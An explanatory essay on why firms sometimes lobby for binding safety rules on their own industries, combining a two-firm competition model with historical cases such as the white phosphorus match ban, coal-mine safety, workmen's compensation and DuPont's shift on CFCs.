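# When industries ask for binding safety rules: historical cases, their conditions, and AI

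## Why a firm might ask for a rule that costs it money

Safety regulation requires companies to spend money on preventing harm, such as by testing a product, fitting a guard, replacing a poisonous ingredient or keeping records for an inspector. Companies usually oppose it, but some manufacturers, traders and trade associations have asked governments to impose safety requirements on their own industries. The large Chicago meatpackers backed federal inspection in 1906. In the 1980s the chemical company DuPont came to support international limits on CFCs, the refrigerant and aerosol gases that damage the ozone layer. American toy makers asked for mandatory testing after the recalls of 2007. Economists and political scientists study such requests to understand who shapes regulation and who benefits from it. The requests are also relevant to developers of advanced artificial intelligence, who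 compete hard with one another and may face safety rules.

It makes sense for a firm to ask for a safety law only when the law changes the behaviour of somebody else, such as a rival, a frightened customer or another legislature. A firm that thinks a precaution is worth the cost can take it without a law, and a firm that doesn't should not want the law either.

*Unilateral care* is safety spending or restraint that one firm takes on while its rivals do not. A *binding rule* is a safety requirement that a law or treaty enforces. A *voluntary code* is a set of safety commitments that an industry sets for itself and that have no legal force. A *substitute* is a safer product or process that can replace a harmful one.

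### Five motives

Two firms can ask for the same rule for different reasons, and those reasons affect which version of the rule they will accept. A firm with the *levelling motive* already bears a safety cost and wants a rule because it would make rivals bear that cost too. A firm with the motive of *raising rivals' costs* wants a rule because it would cost competitors more than it costs the firm itself. The firm can profit from such a rule even if its competitors stay in business, as Parella notes in a review of the economic literature in *Levelling the Field Through Transnational Regulation*. Since levelling is the more respectable motive, a firm that wants to burden its rivals has an incentive to present its case as one about fairness. Yandle, in *Rethinking Protection of Competition and Competitors*, argues that proposals to "level the playing field" in fact favour the firms best placed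 to influence the regulator.

Other requests stem from *shared reputation*, buyers' tendency to blame a whole industry for one firm's failure, and have little to do with differences in firms' costs. Shoppers who come to fear a product stop buying it from careful makers too, so a careful maker may want the law to restrain the industry's worst firm.

A firm may also face a *state patchwork*, meaning different legal requirements in different states for the same product. It may then ask for one national rule, even a fairly strict one, provided that the rule carries *preemption*, a federal law's power to displace state laws on the same subject. According to a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, technology companies often seek regulation to reduce risk and legal uncertainty. Its example is state privacy bills, which differ slightly in breadth and detail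 and each add a compliance cost.

The remaining motive is to head off a harsher rule. When a legislature is going to act anyway, a firm is choosing among rules, and supporting a mild one may be the cheapest way to prevent a severe one.

### Two firms and the cost of care

A small hypothetical example shows how much the levelling motive can explain. Two firms, A and B, sell the same product. Each chooses how much to make, and the price is 12 minus their total output, so extra output from either firm lowers the price for both. Each unit costs 3 to make if the firm takes care and nothing if it doesn't. Buyers cannot tell a careful unit from a careless one.

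Each firm picks the output that earns it the most, given what the other makes. (Economists call this Cournot competition.) If a firm makes q units at a cost of c each and its rival makes r units, its profit is q × (12 − q − r − c), which is largest when q = (12 − r − c)/2. Solving the two firms' equations together gives

output = (12 − 2 × own cost + rival's cost) / 3

At that output, the margin on each unit (price minus cost) equals the number of units sold, so profit is output squared. The appendix to *The Enemy of My Enemy*, a study of firms that support climate regulation, derives formulas of the same form for two companies under a carbon rule.

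| | A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm careful | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Only A careful | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 25 |
| Both firms careful | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |

If A alone pays for care, it loses three-quarters of its profit. Its cost rises by 3 per unit but the price rises by only 1, because B produces more as A produces less. If both firms pay for care, the price rises by 2 and buyers bear most of the cost. A mandate therefore raises A's profit from 4 to 9 without changing what A does for safety, which is a pure case of the levelling motive.

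However, the top row of the table shows that A would earn 16 if it dropped its precautions, compared with 9 under the rule, and it would not have to lobby. Under the rule, A still bears the cost of its precautions, even though its competitors bear the same cost. *Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024) gets a matching result from a much larger model with many firms and countries, in which neither large nor small firms lobby for a rule that raises only per-unit costs. A levelling request therefore needs an explanation of why the firm cannot or will not drop its precautions.

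A also seems to be in a weak political position. It gains 5 from the mandate while B loses 16, so if the two were bidding for a legislator's vote, B could offer more than three times as much. A careful firm in A's position needs allies who want the rule for their own reasons.

A firm can also gain from a rule that raises its rivals' costs more than its own. Suppose a rule costs A 1 per unit and B 3. A's profit is then about 18.8, more than the 16 it would earn if neither firm took care, and B's falls to about 5.4. This comparison gives a rough test of motive, because a firm that only wants levelling would still be better off if no firm had to take care, while a firm that is raising its rivals' costs would not.

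### Why a careful firm does not just stop

Parella writes about multinational companies, and her explanations for why a firm cannot drop its precautions fit them best. One is that a home country's law may still apply to the firm abroad, as American law against foreign bribery does. Another is that following a single standard everywhere can save money. A manufacturer that sells in both strict and lax countries may find one production line cheaper than two, and its lawyers may prefer one company-wide policy because a mistake about which policy applies can lead the firm to break the law. Such a firm meets the strict standard even in lax countries, where it competes with local firms that do not.

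Campaigners can have much the same effect as a law. Activists have more influence over a company with a famous brand, a prestigious product or a large sunk investment in one place than over an obscure supplier of the same goods. When the more exposed company signs a code of conduct and the obscure one does not, their costs diverge. Parella observes that companies in this position may try to bind their rivals through an industry code before, or instead of, going to a government. Conviction can also be a motive, though it falls outside her account. An owner who has seen what a process does to the workforce may refuse to go back to it, however profitable it is. This is consistent with economic theory, provided the firm can survive on a profit of 4.

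A binding rule is still not the firm's first choice. A company under a strict home law can lobby to weaken that law, to introduce similar laws in the lax countries where it competes, or to get a treaty that covers everybody. Weakening the home law is the most direct way to compete on equal terms, and in the example it is worth 16 against 9. Firms turn to the other options when weakening the home law is not politically possible.

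A careful firm may also want no rule at all. Taking care can signal quality that customers and investors could not otherwise check, and Parella notes that a firm which profits from the signal has little reason to share it. If buyers in the example recognise careful units and pay 4 more for each, the premium more than covers the cost of care, and A earns about 21.8 when it alone takes care. Under a mandate, B's units carry the same premium and A's profit falls to about 18.8. An observer therefore cannot infer from voluntary care alone that a firm wants its competitors to be bound too.

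### When care protects the market itself

So far nothing happens to the market if both firms are careless. Suppose instead that carelessness by either firm sooner or later causes an accident that drives buyers away. If both firms are careful, they preserve a market worth 10 more to each of them. One careful firm can't preserve it alone, because buyers will blame both firms for the other's accident.

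Each firm now earns 19 when both are careful and 16 when neither is, so both would prefer that both be careful. But if A is careful, B earns 25 by cheating and only 19 by being careful too, and A faces the same temptation. If each expects the other to cheat, neither will want to be the careful firm left with 4, and they end up at 16. Both therefore prefer a mandate to the careless outcome, and neither has to be unusually virtuous or under any special legal burden to do so. We no longer need to explain why the firm does not simply stop, because it may well have stopped, or never started, and want the rule anyway.

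Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* gives the classic parallel. After a hockey stick injured the brain of Teddy Green, a Boston player, *Newsweek* explained why other players still would not wear helmets voluntarily. Some were vain, some feared ridicule, and many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage on the ice. The magazine expected helmets to spread only through fear of injuries like Green's or through a rule making them mandatory. According to a column on Schelling's work in the Taipei Times (2005), players who skated without helmets almost always voted for such a rule in secret ballots, where they had less reason to hide their real preferences.

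Whether firms want a binding rule depends on how much the preserved market is worth. If it is worth less than 7 per firm, both firms do better in the careless world (9 plus anything less than 7 falls short of 16), and neither wants the rule. If it is worth more than 16 per firm, cheating is no longer profitable, and a voluntary code could hold without enforcement once both firms trusted it. Between 7 and 16, firms want the careful outcome but cannot rely on each other to produce it, so they want a rule that binds them both. Firms in a real industry would have to estimate these values, and they may disagree about which range they are in.

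Firm A, which is already careful, has far more to gain from the mandate in this version than in the plain one. The mandate raises A's payoff from 4 to 19 and lowers B's by only 6, so A now has more at stake than its opponent.

### Six conditions

The arithmetic suggests *six conditions* that should make a request for binding rules more likely, and more likely to be sincere. They serve as a checklist for the historical cases. No single motive requires all six. For example, a firm may want to head off a harsher bill even if it isn't already careful.

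1. **The firm bears a cost of care that it cannot easily shed.** Without this, a firm in the plain version of the example drops its precautions and earns 16.

2. **The harm is visible, and people trace it to the industry.** The extra 10 exists only if buyers notice accidents and hold the trade responsible. A slow poison that doctors put down to something else threatens nobody's sales.

3. **An affordable safer way exists.** This may be a substitute or just a better procedure. If care costs 5 per unit instead of 3, two careful firms earn about 15.4 each even with the preserved market included, and both go back to preferring the careless world.

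4. **Some rule looks likely anyway.** A firm then stops comparing the proposed rule with no rule and starts comparing it with whatever the legislature would otherwise pass.

5. **Compliance can be checked.** A mandate that nobody enforces leaves the reward for cheating where it was. In the version with a market to protect, cheating gains a firm 6, so an inspector who catches one cheat in three needs a fine of more than 18 to deter it. If inspectors cannot tell careful production from careless at all, the honest firm is back at 4 with extra paperwork.

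6. **The rule reaches all serious rivals, foreign ones included.** A third firm, selling into the same market from abroad, shows why. With A alone careful, A earns about 0.6. A domestic mandate on A and B raises that to about 2.3, and a rule that binds all three raises it to about 5.1. The domestic mandate also lifts the foreign firm from about 14.1 to 20.3, which makes it the chief winner from a law that does not touch it. *The Enemy of My Enemy* proves the general version of this for its own model: foreign firms' profits always rise as domestic regulation tightens.

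The last condition is not absolute. In the three-firm example, A still gains something from a purely domestic rule, because B is a rival too. But A may no longer have a reason to fight hard for such a rule, and B gets a respectable argument against it.

### Inferring the motive

A firm's letter asking a legislator for a rule is weak evidence of any one motive, because a firm could write the same letter for any of the five. Suppose a legislature is about to require precautions costing 6 per unit, which would leave each firm in the original example with a profit of 4. A milder bill, costing 3 per unit, would leave each with 9. Both firms will testify for the milder bill, and can do so truthfully, though they would prefer no bill and a profit of 16.

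A group's public position may express what it wants or the best it thinks it can get. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, call this ambiguity the "problem of preferences" and the second kind of position an "induced" or "strategic" preference. An observer who sees only the final contest between two bills will miss the more important question of why those two were the options.

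Broockman (2012), in *The “Problem of Preferences”*, shows how badly the record can mislead. His case is Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, which is not a safety rule but has unusually full archives. In February 1965, months before the programme became law, an official of the National Association of Manufacturers wrote to a friendly congressman, John Byrnes, that industry could strongly support features of his plan for voluntary federal insurance. Peter Swenson, a historian of the welfare state, took the letter as a sign that business interests had shifted. Broockman looked further back and found that, until the election of November 1964, the association had opposed any such programme and told its field staff to mobilise businesses against it. After the Democratic landslide, the association wrote in its own records that passage was probably inevitable and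 recommended Byrnes's plan for that reason. When it polled its members in January 1965, they were almost unanimously opposed to Medicare in any form. The letter listed five advantages of Byrnes's plan, all of them over the administration's bill rather than over having no programme.

The letter was private, but even private letters do not settle the matter by themselves, because people leave out the context they share when they write to each other. The tactic also failed. The committee chairman, Wilbur Mills, added Byrnes's plan to the administration's and produced a larger programme than either side had expected.

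Broockman gives three reasons to misstate a preference besides backing the least bad of the likely outcomes. A group may offer support to gain a seat in the negotiations, or accept more now to shape the politics that follow. It may also publicly oppose a rule it supports, hoping for further concessions. A firm's public position can therefore overstate or understate its support for a rule.

His remedy is to follow the same actor's stated position over time and across audiences. A firm that asked for a safety rule when no bill was in prospect was probably not trying to head one off, but support that appears within weeks of an election or a scandal may be an attempt to do so. Internal records are most useful when they compare the rule with no rule at all. It also matters who would pay. If the firm already meets the standard and its rivals could meet it at a similar cost, it is reasonable to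 think the firm wants to level the playing field. If the proposal consists largely of licences, laboratories and reports that small competitors cannot afford, the firm may be trying to raise rivals' costs, even if it says it wants fairness.

The laws a firm tries to remove are also evidence of its motive. If a firm insists that a national standard preempt state laws, and loses interest when it won't, the firm is mainly concerned with the patchwork of state laws. If a firm first tried to repeal the law binding it, and asked to extend that law to competitors only when repeal failed, it would have preferred repeal. It still genuinely wants its competitors bound by the same law, but as a second choice.

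Official lobbying records are a limited guide to which firms favor regulation. American disclosure filings list what a company lobbied on but do not clearly label the side it took, and many show no position at all. Macedoni and Weinberger give the example of a filing that ends in the word "support", where the company was supporting a resolution against an Environmental Protection Agency finding on greenhouse gases. A search for supportive words would have counted that company as favoring regulation.

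Statements that firms make long after a law passes may not show what they wanted beforehand, and Hacker and Pierson warn against treating later acceptance as evidence of earlier support. Some companies do change their minds, but others may accept a law because they have given up on repeal or have weakened it during implementation. The firms in an industry also change, so a survey taken twenty years later leaves out those that the rule helped to close.

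## Makers undercut by less careful rivals: pottery, coal and matches

In 1863 twenty-six firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, the centre of the English trade, petitioned for "some legislative enactment" on child labour. The signatories, who included Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, deplored the conditions in which children worked but held that no agreement among manufacturers could end them. Karl Marx took the petition from the first report of the Children's Employment Commission, a government inquiry, and quoted part of it in a footnote to chapter 10 of *Capital* (1867). He used it to argue that competition, more than the character of any particular owner, decides how an industry treats its workers.

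The petition only partly fits the levelling motive, because the potters were not yet bearing the cost of shorter hours for children. By Marx's account, they could not afford to limit those hours while their competitors did not, so they were offering to start if everybody else had to. A government commission was already examining their trade, so a law was reasonably likely, and Parliament brought the potteries under the Factory Acts in 1864. We cannot tell from the signatures alone how far the firms acted from regret and how far from prudence.

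The Act of 1864 also covered match factories. Match makers in several countries later asked for a rule for much the same reasons as the potters, and they left a fuller record.

### A safer match, sold and withdrawn

Ordinary American matches in 1900 lit on any rough surface because their heads contained white phosphorus, a poison. Its fumes and particles reached the people who mixed the paste, dipped the splints and packed the boxes. It usually entered the body through a decayed tooth. The gum swelled, the teeth fell out, and the jawbone slowly died and came away as pus, which drained into the mouth or broke out through the neck. Doctors called the disease phosphorus necrosis, and workers called it phossy jaw. Surgeons often had to remove a whole jaw to stop it, and some patients died.

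The economist John B. Andrews described all this in a study for the federal Bureau of Labor (1910). He was also secretary of the American Association for Labor Legislation (AALL), a group of reform-minded academics who went on to lead the campaign against the poison. He was therefore not neutral, but his cases are specific. Some makers had been claiming that the country had seen no serious trouble for twenty years. The Bureau's agents visited 15 of the country's 16 match factories and learned of 16 definite cases. They missed others because they spoke mostly to managers and to employees on the premises. Andrews went to workers' homes around three of the factories and found 82 cases. At one of the most modern factories he traced 40 cases, and 15 of those people had lost one or both jaws.

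The 15 factories employed 3,591 people. About 65% of them, and 95% of the women, worked where the fumes could reach them.

Few buyers knew any of this. Sick workers tended to leave without telling even their friends at work why, and those who stayed feared losing their jobs if they talked. One physician treating a very serious case did not know what kind of phosphorus the local factory used. The match trade therefore did not meet the second of the six conditions, that the harm is visible and people trace it to the industry. Nothing in Andrews's study suggests that any maker was losing customers over phossy jaw.

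Experts working for the French government, which had a monopoly on making matches, found a substitute for white phosphorus. Sesquisulphide of phosphorus gave a match that would strike anywhere without poisoning the people who made it. France switched to it and banned white phosphorus in 1897. The state had a strong financial reason to change, because it had been paying compensation for sickness and death out of its match profits and had no competitor to undercut it.

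An American company tried selling the new kind of match in about 1904 or 1905. Andrews left its name blank, but it was probably the Diamond Match Company, the dominant maker, which held the American patent. The company sold thousands of boxes and advertised them in its boxes of ordinary matches. The new matches struck well on wood and cloth, which disproved a claim in the trade that the American climate would spoil them. One factory superintendent told Andrews how much he had liked making a match whose head "a baby might suck and still not die". But the new match cost slightly more to make, less than 5% more by the company president's later estimate, and buyers who had never heard of phossy jaw did not ask for it, so the company went back to the poisonous kind.

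*Kindling a Flame under Federalism* (Moss 1994), a history of the match campaign, gives the usual price of a box of 500 to 1,000 matches as about five cents, so the safer match would have cost at most a quarter of a cent more per box. In the two-firm example of the first section, an extra cost equal to 5% of the price would lower a firm's profit by about 6.6% if it paid alone and about 3.3% if both firms paid. A maker with thinner margins would lose a larger share of its profit. Andrews thought competition in matches was too keen for any one maker to accept even this small extra cost alone.

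He also thought that many makers would gladly switch if their rivals had to, based on statements from three firms. The owner of the patent had offered in writing to let other makers use it on equal terms if the law prohibited white phosphorus. Two other large makers, one in Ohio and one in Pennsylvania, said they would gladly conform to a uniform law. Three firms are a small sample, and as a campaigner he had good reason to report willing ones. But Moss, who had the association's letters and the records of the congressional hearings, also found that nearly all the interested parties supported a legal ban.

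### Why no government would act first

Governments had the same difficulty as the makers. In 1890 the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, invited the European powers to a conference on labour law. Moss quotes him telling his ambassadors that competition in world trade made it impossible to protect one country's workers without damaging that country's ability to compete.

Belgian match makers reasoned in the same way. Their government, like most in Europe at first, tried to make white phosphorus safe by regulating its use. Such rules could require dental inspections at the employer's expense, separate wash rooms and lunch rooms, and factories built to government plans. Andrews reports that the Belgian makers found their rules so irksome that by 1895 they wanted white phosphorus banned as soon as other countries would do the same. A common ban would have freed them from the rules without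 the disadvantage against foreign makers that a ban in Belgium alone would have brought. Their request therefore combined levelling with a wish for cheaper regulation.

Fear of foreign competition also delayed a ban in Britain. *A historical review of 'phossy jaw'* (Devlin, 2023) quotes an 1899 newspaper's concern that the export trade would be "driven into the hands of competitors working under no restriction". Britain relied on factory rules instead and enforced them weakly. Bryant and May, a large London match manufacturer, failed to report 17 cases of poisoning after assuring inspectors that its workers were healthy, and paid about £25 in fines and costs.

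In 1906 a conference at Berne produced a treaty that committed each member to ban the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches. Germany, France, Italy, Denmark, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland signed it. The import ban was essential to the agreement because it protected makers from rivals in countries that stayed out, although it could do so only in the makers' home market. Sweden, for example, did not allow white phosphorus matches at home but let its factories keep making them for export, including to the United States.

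Britain passed a ban in December 1908 and joined the treaty. Belgium was not among the first signatories, despite what its makers had wanted in 1895. *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks* (Ward, 1926) lists it among the many countries that had joined by 1925.

The United States did not sign. Under the constitutional law of the time, the federal government had no power to regulate manufacture within a state. The states did have that power, but each feared that if it acted first, its match factories would move to another state. Moss calls this "degenerative competition", and other writers call it a race to the bottom. Leading makers and reformers agreed on what the law should say, but no legislature was both able and willing to pass it.

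The reformers got round the problem with a tax. Their adviser Miles Dawson pointed to Supreme Court decisions upholding federal taxes designed to suppress state bank notes and coloured margarine. Russia had already shown that such a tax could work on matches. It had taxed white phosphorus matches since 1892 and doubled the tax in 1905, and by 1906 they made up only one in fifty Russian matches.

The AALL drafted a bill, and Representative John Esch introduced it in 1910. The House passed a later version by 162 votes to 31, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes, and it became law on 9 April 1912 as *An Act To provide for a tax upon white phosphorus matches* (1912). The tax was two cents per hundred matches, or ten to twenty cents on a box of 500 to 1,000 that sold for five cents. No maker could pay that and still compete. The Act also banned imports from January 1913 and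 exports from January 1914, which closed the gap that Sweden was using. The tax applied from July 1913, except that makers had until January 1915 to sell existing stock.

Compliance was easy to check. Every packet of white phosphorus matches had to carry a tax stamp, importers needed a certificate from the foreign government, and chemists soon developed a quick test to distinguish white phosphorus from related harmless substances. *Matchmakers' "phossy jaw" eradicated* (1996) attributes the disappearance of phossy jaw from match making to the tax and the safe alternative together.

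The match law did not cover other uses of white phosphorus, and by 1925 phossy jaw had reappeared in the fireworks trade. Ward found that 3 of the country's 57 fireworks factories were using the poison. The other 54 managed without it, although the law did not require them to, so competition does not force every trade into the most dangerous method. Congress also could not always use its taxing power to stop harmful practices. In 1922 the Supreme Court struck down a federal tax aimed at child labour.

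### What Diamond Match gained

Henry Farnam, a Yale economist and one of the AALL's leaders, recalled in a 1916 letter that Diamond had denied having any cases of the disease and began to help only after the association had documented them. Moss, who cites the letter, adds that the company's dentist had apparently overlooked cases to keep his job. Farnam was writing several years later and from the reformers' side, but his account agrees with a statement made at the start of the 1909 inquiry, when the dentist of the country's "principal" match company told investigators that it had had no bad cases for four years. Official histories, by contrast, have treated Diamond as a benefactor. Ward and the U.S. Department of Labor's *Progressive Ideas*, a chapter on workplace safety in the early twentieth century, both say that it "generously" allowed other makers to use its patent.

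If Diamond was the company that had tried the harmless match, it was no longer bearing the extra cost, so cost alone cannot explain why it came to support a ban. The most likely explanation is publicity. After Andrews visited workers' homes and the government published his findings, Diamond could no longer expect to keep using the poison quietly. It could either switch alone and pay more than its rivals, or support a ban that would make them switch too.

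Diamond's patent offer was shrewd, and at first it cost the company very little. While white phosphorus stayed legal, few rivals would want the right to make a more expensive match. Under a ban, every rival would need that right from Diamond. Diamond's 1910 licence even specified how competitors had to pack their matches, supposedly for safety. When asked at a congressional hearing whether the independent makers had accepted the agreement because it was sound business or because they felt compelled to, their representative answered, "Through fear of impending legislation." At that stage, the plan could as easily have raised rivals' costs above Diamond's as made costs equal across the industry.

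Diamond then gave way in stages. It offered the independents a revised agreement in December 1910 and later assigned the patent to trustees. The trustees asked President Taft to call on the company to abandon the patent, and the Commissioner of Patents cancelled it in early 1911. *Annotations* (1911), a note in the British journal *The Hospital*, welcomed the news and blamed the patents for having kept other firms on white phosphorus. The patents cannot be the whole explanation, because Diamond owned them and its own workers were getting phossy jaw.

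Diamond gave up whatever royalties and control a ban would have brought it when it surrendered the patent. It still benefited from the law, which ended the scandal at a cost that every maker shared. The import ban also helped, but only a little, since the country imported about $221,000 worth of matches in 1908, roughly 4% of the value of American factories' output in 1905.

Diamond probably did not intend the law to drive its smaller rivals out of business. The industry was already shrinking, from 75 factories in 1870 to 37 in 1880, the year of Diamond's founding, and 16 in 1909. A company with that aim had a better model in Europe, where detailed factory rules had helped to push small makers out of business. Andrews expected that changing to sesquisulphide would require no expensive new equipment, so a ban with a free patent would affect large and small makers in much the same way. Diamond's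 conduct was more strategic than generous, but once the reformers and Taft had removed the patent from the bargain, the ban did little more than put competing makers on an equal footing.

### Coal mines

Coal operators faced the same rivalry between states but had no such simple solution. William Graebner's *Coal-Mining Safety in the Progressive Era* (1976) describes operators who wanted uniform mine-safety law across the states. Moss counts Graebner's work among the most valuable on how competition between states held back protective laws. A coal mine cannot move to a state with laxer rules, as a match factory can, but its customers can buy coal mined there. If Illinois required better ventilation and Indiana did not, an Illinois operator would have paid more to produce each ton while competing with Indiana coal.

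The match campaign had to remove only one ingredient, and makers had a ready replacement. Mine safety depends on ventilation, roof supports, explosives, lamps and daily supervision. A stamp on a load of coal could not show whether the operator had attended to these, so a prohibitive tax was of little use. The coal industry met the third condition (an affordable safer way) and the fifth (compliance that can be checked) much less fully than the match trade did.

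A request for uniform law is also ambiguous. An operator in a strict state gets relief if the lax states tighten their laws or, at less cost to him, if his own state loosens its law. His request is good evidence that he resents the difference, but how much safety he wants has to be judged from the standard he proposes.

The operators did not get a national safety code. After an explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed more than 360 miners in December 1907, Congress set up the Bureau of Mines in 1910. The bureau could do research and teach safer methods, but its staff had no right to enter and inspect a mine until 1941.

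### Workmen's compensation

In the same decade, large employers supported another safety-related law, workmen's compensation, which spread through the states without help from Congress. Until then, an injured American worker usually had to sue his employer and prove fault. Many workers got nothing, while a few won large sums. As juries grew more sympathetic and states made fault easier to prove, awards became larger and more frequent, and many companies took out expensive liability insurance. Workmen's compensation replaced these lawsuits with a fixed payment for every injury, whoever was to blame. Employers paid premiums to fund it, and workers gave up the right to sue.

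U.S. Steel, International Harvester (a maker of farm machinery) and several other large corporations set up their own compensation schemes. They soon saw that smaller companies lacked the resources to do the same and, according to the U.S. Department of Labor, endorsed compensation laws so that every company would be covered. Of the firms in this section, these best fit the definition of the levelling motive, because they were already paying for a protection that their smaller competitors did not provide and kept paying for it while they asked for the law.

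The law also benefited them by replacing an unpredictable cost with a limited one, which a company might want even if it had no competitors. The National Association of Manufacturers backed the laws too, and state commissions that studied the question from 1909 onwards reported that most employers were in favour. Firms' wish to level costs with their rivals doesn't easily explain such wide support on its own, since many of the supporters must have had no scheme of their own.

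Forty states passed compensation laws between 1911 and 1920, and each could have feared for its industries just as the match states did. According to Moss, this fear did not stop them because employers in every state were already liable for accidents under the common law, so compensation mostly replaced an existing cost. A manufacturer made the same point in the trade journal *The Iron Age* in 1916, but warned that a state which adopted health or unemployment insurance would put its industries at a severe disadvantage, because those costs would be new. Neither kind of insurance overcame that objection during the period.

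The compensation laws also demanded little of employers on safety. Supporters had expected employers to prevent accidents to earn lower premiums, but the average premium was so low that a good record saved a company very little. The laws improved safety more through the insurers, whose inspectors visited factories and helped employers remove dangerous machinery and end dangerous practices.

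## A known substitute and a shrinking market: DuPont and CFCs

By the late 1970s the American chemical company DuPont had identified several possible replacements for CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons), but they cost more, and customers had no reason to pay extra while they could still buy CFCs. The company that withdrew its harmless match in about 1905 had faced the same problem. DuPont shelved its substitutes and opposed further regulation for several years. In 1986, however, DuPont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, called for an international limit on them.

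In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) reconstructed DuPont's decisions with help from company officials. They argue that DuPont's economic interests shaped the eventual treaty, along with public alarm over the ozone hole and the threat of stricter American law.

### The ozone theory and the aerosol ban

General Motors' laboratories developed CFCs in the 1920s, and DuPont sold them under the name Freon. They were cheap and not poisonous, unlike some earlier refrigerants. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow foam insulation and clean electronic parts. By the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

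In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs were drifting up to the stratosphere, breaking down there and releasing chlorine. The chlorine would turn ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom could destroy a great many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it can cause skin cancer and damage crops.

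DuPont and other chemical companies paid for academic research into the theory and asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont officials pledged to stop making the chemicals "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment", but did not say who would decide what was credible. The company warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans and contributed $8 billion a year to the economy.

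Consumers began turning away from CFC aerosols before research had confirmed the harm. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and other companies followed. Their decisions put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, New York required warning labels, and in 1978 the federal government banned all but essential aerosol uses. People could connect the suspected harm with a can on the bathroom shelf and buy something else, whereas few buyers of matches had heard of phossy jaw, even though it was well documented by 1910.

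American producers now had more factory capacity than they could use. CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade, and DuPont had to give its large customers substantial discounts. Most European governments rejected the American approach, so Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and Atochem in France could keep selling CFCs for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that DuPont and other American makers lost about 20% of the global market. European firms gained this share because they kept their home aerosol market after the Americans had lost theirs. They probably did not gain it by undercutting DuPont in the United States, because CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price and producers mostly sold near their factories.

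### Substitutes without buyers

In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the restrictions beyond aerosols and eventually ban CFCs. The National Academy of Sciences had just predicted that CFCs would destroy 16% of the ozone layer. DuPont helped organise producers and users into the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which opposed the plan.

DuPont published the results of its research on substitutes in the same year. It had found several compounds that met its environmental criteria and could replace CFCs in some but not all uses. DuPont was lobbying against a ban, even though a ban would have created a market for these compounds.

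The pressure soon faded. New reports from the Academy cut the predicted ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in more regulation. DuPont stopped funding its work on substitutes. Estimates of what it had spent vary widely. One is $3–4 million a year, while Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* gives a figure of about $70 million for the second half of the 1970s. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

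DuPont did not want a rule on CFCs in 1980, but it was not hostile to regulation in general. Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who became chairman in 1974, thought the chemical industry's habit of fighting every environmental bill was counterproductive. Under him, DuPont helped draft the 1976 law on toxic chemicals. In 1980 it broke with its own trade association to support a law that made companies pay for cleaning up abandoned waste sites. A safer alternative to CFCs, the third of the six conditions, was evidently not enough to make DuPont want a rule.

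### From opposition to phase-out

In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Nobody had predicted this "hole", and researchers disagreed about whether chlorine or a natural process was causing it. But it alarmed the public far more than earlier forecasts of slow decline. American environmental groups demanded immediate cuts in 1986, and EPA officials said only an 85% reduction in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere.

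In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to review the evidence. They knew from industry data that CFC production was rising again, because demand from refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the lost demand from aerosols. When they put continued growth into the atmospheric models, almost every scenario showed a significant loss of ozone. They concluded that production should not rise above its existing level, and senior management agreed.

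The company announced its new position that September in a statement signed by Joseph Glas, who ran the Freon division. DuPont now supported a United Nations protocol to limit worldwide emissions. Glas still saw no immediate danger in current emissions and cited measurements showing no persistent change in global ozone over twenty years. He did not mention the Antarctic hole. He argued that emissions were growing, that nobody could say what rate of growth was safe, and that finding out might take decades. He added that substitutes could be available in volume in about five years, but that neither the market nor regulation had given companies enough incentive to produce them.

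Falkner writes that DuPont "single-handedly" destroyed a united industry front against international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe describe DuPont as more careful. It worked through the Alliance to persuade CFC users, and made its decision public only after the Alliance had announced its own change of position. European producers were harder to persuade. They suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes, and agreed only to limits that allowed some growth.

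The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, went further than the freeze DuPont first had in mind. It required developed countries to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. DuPont supported the treaty while still saying that the science justified a limit but not an immediate reduction. When senators urged the company in early 1988 to stop making CFCs, it refused and called drastic cuts unwarranted.

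DuPont reversed its position within weeks. On 15 March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone had fallen by 1.7–3% over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6% there in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended that DuPont end nearly all CFC production, and by the end of the month the company had announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

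Governments adopted the same goal in London in June 1990, when they revised the protocol to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000. The European Community had argued for 1997, but DuPont doubted this was feasible, and the date backed by the United States and Japan prevailed. A year later DuPont was encouraging the EPA to move faster. President George H. W. Bush then moved the American deadline up to the end of 1995.

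### How a ban could pay

CFCs had become a commodity that many firms could make and customers bought mainly on price. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. At five times the price, it could sell a fifth of the volume and still take in the same revenue. The substitutes cost more to make, but DuPont still expected higher margins because it would face fewer competitors. Each substitute needed difficult chemical engineering and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Fewer than half a dozen large companies were well placed to supply them, and each planned to specialise in particular compounds. Maxwell and Briscoe identify small producers, especially in developing countries, as the main losers. The treaty was therefore also a way for DuPont to raise its rivals' costs.

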